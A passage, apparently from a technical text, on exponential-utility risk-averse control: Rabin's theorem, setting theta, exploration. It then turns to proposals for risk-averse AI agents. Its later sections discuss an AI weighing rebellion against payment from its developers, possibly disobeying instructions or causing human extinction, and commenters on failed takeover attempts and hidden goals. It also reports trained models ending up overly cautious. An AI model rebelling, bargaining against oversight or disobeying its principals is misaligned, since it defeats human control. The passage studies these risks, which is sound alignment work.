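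The designer can fix this by adding the reserves to the state and penalizing bankruptcy, but this requires the larger table that the exponential was supposed to avoid. The problem is often smaller for machines, because past damage that affects what can happen next, such as a worn bearing, already belongs in the state.

Another difficulty is that the exponential criterion does not become less cautious when independent choices are repeated. At $\theta=0.002$, it favours S over R. Since the certainty equivalents of independent choices add, it also favours choosing S 10,000 times over choosing R 10,000 times. Choosing S every time costs 120,000. Choosing R every time costs about 110,000 on average, and exceeds 120,000 only if there are at least 21 accidents, which has a probability of about 0.16%. Many people would switch to R if they knew they would face the choice this often.

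Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose giving AI agents exponential utility, treats it as a strength that these agents don't become risk-neutral when they expect many repetitions or have many copies. Agents with many other kinds of risk aversion could reason their way back to risk neutrality in those situations.

For an operator with 10,000 ordinary decisions, however, the result suggests that θ is too large. The criterion becomes strongly risk-averse on a scale of $1/\theta=500$, which is tiny compared with a total of 110,000. A designer who chooses θ based on how much risk is acceptable in one decision, then applies it to a whole mission, may get far more caution than intended. The designer should instead ask how much risk is acceptable in the mission's total cost.

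### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if a person maximises the expected value of a concave utility of wealth, modest caution over small stakes implies extreme caution over large ones. If she would turn down an even chance of losing \$100 or winning \$110 whatever her wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing \$1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

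This is because refusing the small bet means that gaining \$110 would add less utility than losing \$100 would take away. If her utility is concave, an extra dollar must therefore be worth less than 10/11 as much to her at the top of this \$210 range as at the bottom. Because she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar falls by at least this factor over each further \$210. That value shrinks geometrically, so even an unlimited prize adds only a finite amount of utility.

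Exponential utility always meets the theorem's condition because the choices it implies don't depend on wealth. A decision maker with this utility turns down the small bet only if θ is at least 0.00091 per dollar. At that value, they also turn down any 50–50 bet that could lose them more than \$763, however large the possible gain.

Rabin criticized using such utilities to describe people, who often refuse the small bet but would accept a very favourable large one. The designer of a controller has no existing behaviour to explain and can choose θ to suit the large losses. The controller will then be nearly risk-neutral about small losses, which does little harm.

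But the theorem limits what we can do with a single θ. The table gives the certainty equivalent of a loss that is equally likely to be 0 or $k$.

| θk | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent as a share of k | 51% | 62% | 93% | 99% |

The controller is nearly risk-neutral about costs well below $1/\theta$ and behaves almost like a worst-case planner for costs well above it. No single value of $\theta$ can therefore make a robot moderately cautious about both wasting a minute and destroying a warehouse.

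### Small probabilities that decide everything

Suppose a run normally costs about zero but has a small probability $p$ of costing $c$. The average exponential is then about $1+p\,e^{\theta c}$, so the disaster supplies more than half of it once $p\,e^{\theta c}$ exceeds 1. Beyond that point, the certainty equivalent is close to its earlier lower bound,

$$c-\frac1\theta\log\frac1p .$$

In an example from Forethought with $\theta=0.01$, an AI that wants more blue paperclips and fewer red ones refuses a near-certainty of arbitrarily many blue paperclips because of a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Here $p\,e^{\theta c}$ is 4.9. If the possible loss were half as large, at 1,000 red paperclips, the figure would be only 0.0002 and the AI would accept.

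No designer can estimate a probability of one in 100 million from ordinary operating data, so the choice may depend on a guess. The formula uses the logarithm of $p$, so a tenfold error in the guess shifts the certainty equivalent by only about $2.3/\theta$, whereas an error in $c$ shifts it by the full amount of the error.

A designer can also set in advance a minimum probability below which an outcome cannot determine the choice. If that minimum is $p_{\min}$ and no run can cost more than $c_{\max}$, keeping θ below $\log(1/p_{\min})/c_{\max}$ enforces it. For a maximum cost of 1,000 and a minimum probability of one in a million, θ must stay below 0.0138. This rule doesn't work for a system that never stops, because the total cost then has no maximum even if the running cost does.

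When the running cost is unbounded, breakdown limits how large $\theta$ can be, and optimal policies become extreme before $\theta$ reaches that limit. The ship's optimal gain, for example, doubles from 5 at $\theta=0.96$ to 10 at $\theta=0.99$.

### Three rules for setting θ

A designer can choose θ by setting a limit on the effect of disturbances, by estimating how wrong the model may be, or by specifying an average cost that must be very unlikely. The table applies each rule to the ship, whose risk-neutral policy has a gain of 1 and an average cost of 0.5.

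| Rule | What the designer specifies | θ | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance bound | γ² = 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.24 | 0.67 |
| Entropy budget | Relative entropy of 0.5 per unit of time | 0.65 | 1.68 | 0.57 |
| Tail probability | Average costs above 1 are intolerable | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The rules give different values of θ partly because their targets are arbitrary, but they also require the designer to know different things. The disturbance bound sets $\theta=1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$, where $\gamma^2$ is the most that a unit of disturbance energy may add to the cost. The designer doesn't need to know how strong the disturbances will be to use this rule. For the ship, the gain depends only on γ, so a wrong estimate of the noise intensity doesn't affect the policy. The earlier stability theorem for drift errors can guide the choice of γ.

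An entropy budget $r$ instead gives the θ that minimises $\Lambda(\theta)+r/\theta$. In the table, $r=0.5$ corresponds to a steady current of strength 1. Past data can suggest a value of $r$. If $N$ steps of operation agree with the model, an error much larger than $r=3/N$ would probably have shown up, since the data would typically be more than 20 times as likely under the true model. A smaller $r$ gives a smaller θ, so the controller becomes less cautious as evidence for the model accumulates. This is sensible only if the system doesn't change after the data are collected.

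The tail rule picks the θ that maximises $\theta(a-\Lambda(\theta))$, where $a$ is the average cost considered intolerable. For the ship with $a=1$, the resulting bound on the probability of reaching that average falls like $e^{-0.147T}$. An operator may find it easier to name an intolerable cost than a relative entropy. But the rule relies on the model's probabilities of rare events, which are the hardest to check. The entropy budget allows for errors in them.

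The disturbance bound suits outside forces with unknown statistics, and the entropy budget suits a model estimated from data. The tail rule is best when the model is well tested and there is a definite limit on cost.

None of these rules determines whose attitude to risk a system should follow when it acts for other people. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* calls the choice of risk attitude an underappreciated part of aligning AI agents. The parameter θ also doesn't always determine behaviour by itself. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies agents that stop running when their resources run out. The need to keep running can make such an agent risk-averse or risk-seeking, even if the person it works for doesn't face this limit and would prefer a different attitude to risk.

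### Inaction and exploration

A risk-averse controller may stay idle instead of doing useful work if idling is safe. Suppose a robot can stay idle at no cost or do a task that brings a benefit of 10 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing 1,000. The task is worth about 9 on average. Above $\theta\approx0.0036$, the exponential criterion favours staying idle. Above 0.0069, it favours staying idle however large the benefit is, because the accident's contribution to the expected exponential cost alone exceeds the total for staying idle.

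Risk aversion favours predictable outcomes, however, and inaction is not always predictable. An idle ship drifts, so a more risk-averse controller works harder to hold it in place. If the designer includes the harm from leaving a job undone in the objective, a risk-averse controller can also favour doing the job.

A deeper problem is that the infinite-horizon criterion can assign no value to exploration, even when it has an even chance of permanently lowering costs. Suppose an operator pays 12 a day with a familiar method. An untested method costs either 8 or 20 a day, with equal probability, and one day's trial would reveal which. If the operator keeps the new method when it costs 8 and otherwise returns to the old one, the expected long-run cost falls from 12 to 10 a day. But the growth rate is 12 with or without the trial, for every positive θ, because the runs in which the trial fails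 keep costing 12 a day and dominate the average exponential over a long horizon.

The trial does have some value on a finite horizon. Over ten days, the total is 80 or 128 with the trial and 120 without it, and the trial scores better under the exponential criterion when θ is below about 0.084. A designer can also leave exploration to a second policy, as OQ-SAC does in the robot experiments.

### Proposals for risk-averse AI agents

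Forethought's proposal applies the exponential to an AI's own resources, such as money and computing power. It would serve as a second line of defence in case an AI has goals that its developers didn't intend. The target utility for wealth $w$ in dollars is $1-e^{-\alpha w}$, where α has the role of θ. Since this utility can never exceed 1, even control of the universe is worth little more to the AI than a modest sum.

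Suppose an AI believes that a rebellion would succeed with probability 50%, and that its developers would pay it an amount $x$ for cooperating with probability 51%. Failure in either case leaves it with nothing. It cooperates if

$$0.51\,\big(1-e^{-\alpha x}\big)>0.5,$$

which at $\alpha=0.01$ requires about \$394. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost the whole universe.

The range of suitable values is wide. At $\alpha=0.000001$ the payment rises to \$3.94 million, which Forethought still considers affordable for a very capable system. Above $\alpha\approx0.072$, however, the AI is so risk-averse that it would rather steal \$10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of \$394. The deal also fails at any $\alpha$ if the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay.

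An AI with constant absolute risk aversion doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer, and its trainers can tell which choice is correct without knowing what it already owns or expects to receive. These advantages matter less for a machine operator.

Small probabilities of catastrophe can still dominate a risk-averse AI's decisions. Forethought concedes that such an AI might disobey an instruction that slightly raises the risk of catastrophe. Payment helps if the AI could use it to soften the catastrophe. An AI that thinks it has a 90% chance of being able to do so would tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk, while a thousandfold increase would require a 99.9% chance. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. An AI with that combination might try to cause human extinction to prevent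 a small chance of something worse.

In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter argued that developers might prefer risk-seeking AIs because these would attempt takeovers that were likely to fail, and a failed attempt would be more convincing evidence of danger than a deal. Thornley replied that such attempts would need a real chance of success, perhaps above 1%, and that payments could buy both evidence and useful work without that risk. The commenter still thought failed attempts would be stronger evidence, but on balance favoured risk-averse AIs over risk-neutral ones. The commenter also worried that a very cautious AI with hidden goals might never accept a deal.

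Another critic objected that an AI running a company or working on safety has to take risks with resources. Thornley answers that the AI would be cautious only with its own resources. Employers already use bonuses to make risk-averse traders take risks with a fund's money, and developers could do the same with AIs. The critic was more sympathetic to the proposal as a fallback than as the main aim of training.

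Early experiments suggest that training can make a model cautious, but may not make it cautious to the intended degree. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically high stakes. Forethought describes the transfer as substantial but imperfect.

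In one high-stakes question from their benchmark, the AI has \$70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first gains \$28,000 with probability 0.86, the second gains \$890,000 with probability 0.78, and both otherwise lose everything. On average the first gains about \$14,000 and the second about \$679,000. Under the target with $\alpha=0.01$, the first is correct, but its certainty equivalent is only about \$45 higher, because both are close to a loss of \$70,000. At this scale, the target amounts to minimising the probability of the loss, as one would expect from Rabin's theorem.

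In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of a risk-averse character and trained them to behave as if that description were always present. They tested four models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, on questions in new formats. The best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46–57% for models trained on example gambles. For the Gemma models, training on example gambles worked as well or better.

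The largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test its degree of risk aversion. The questions used gambles close to the point of indifference, so the result doesn't show how far the model missed the target. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which was not part of the character description.
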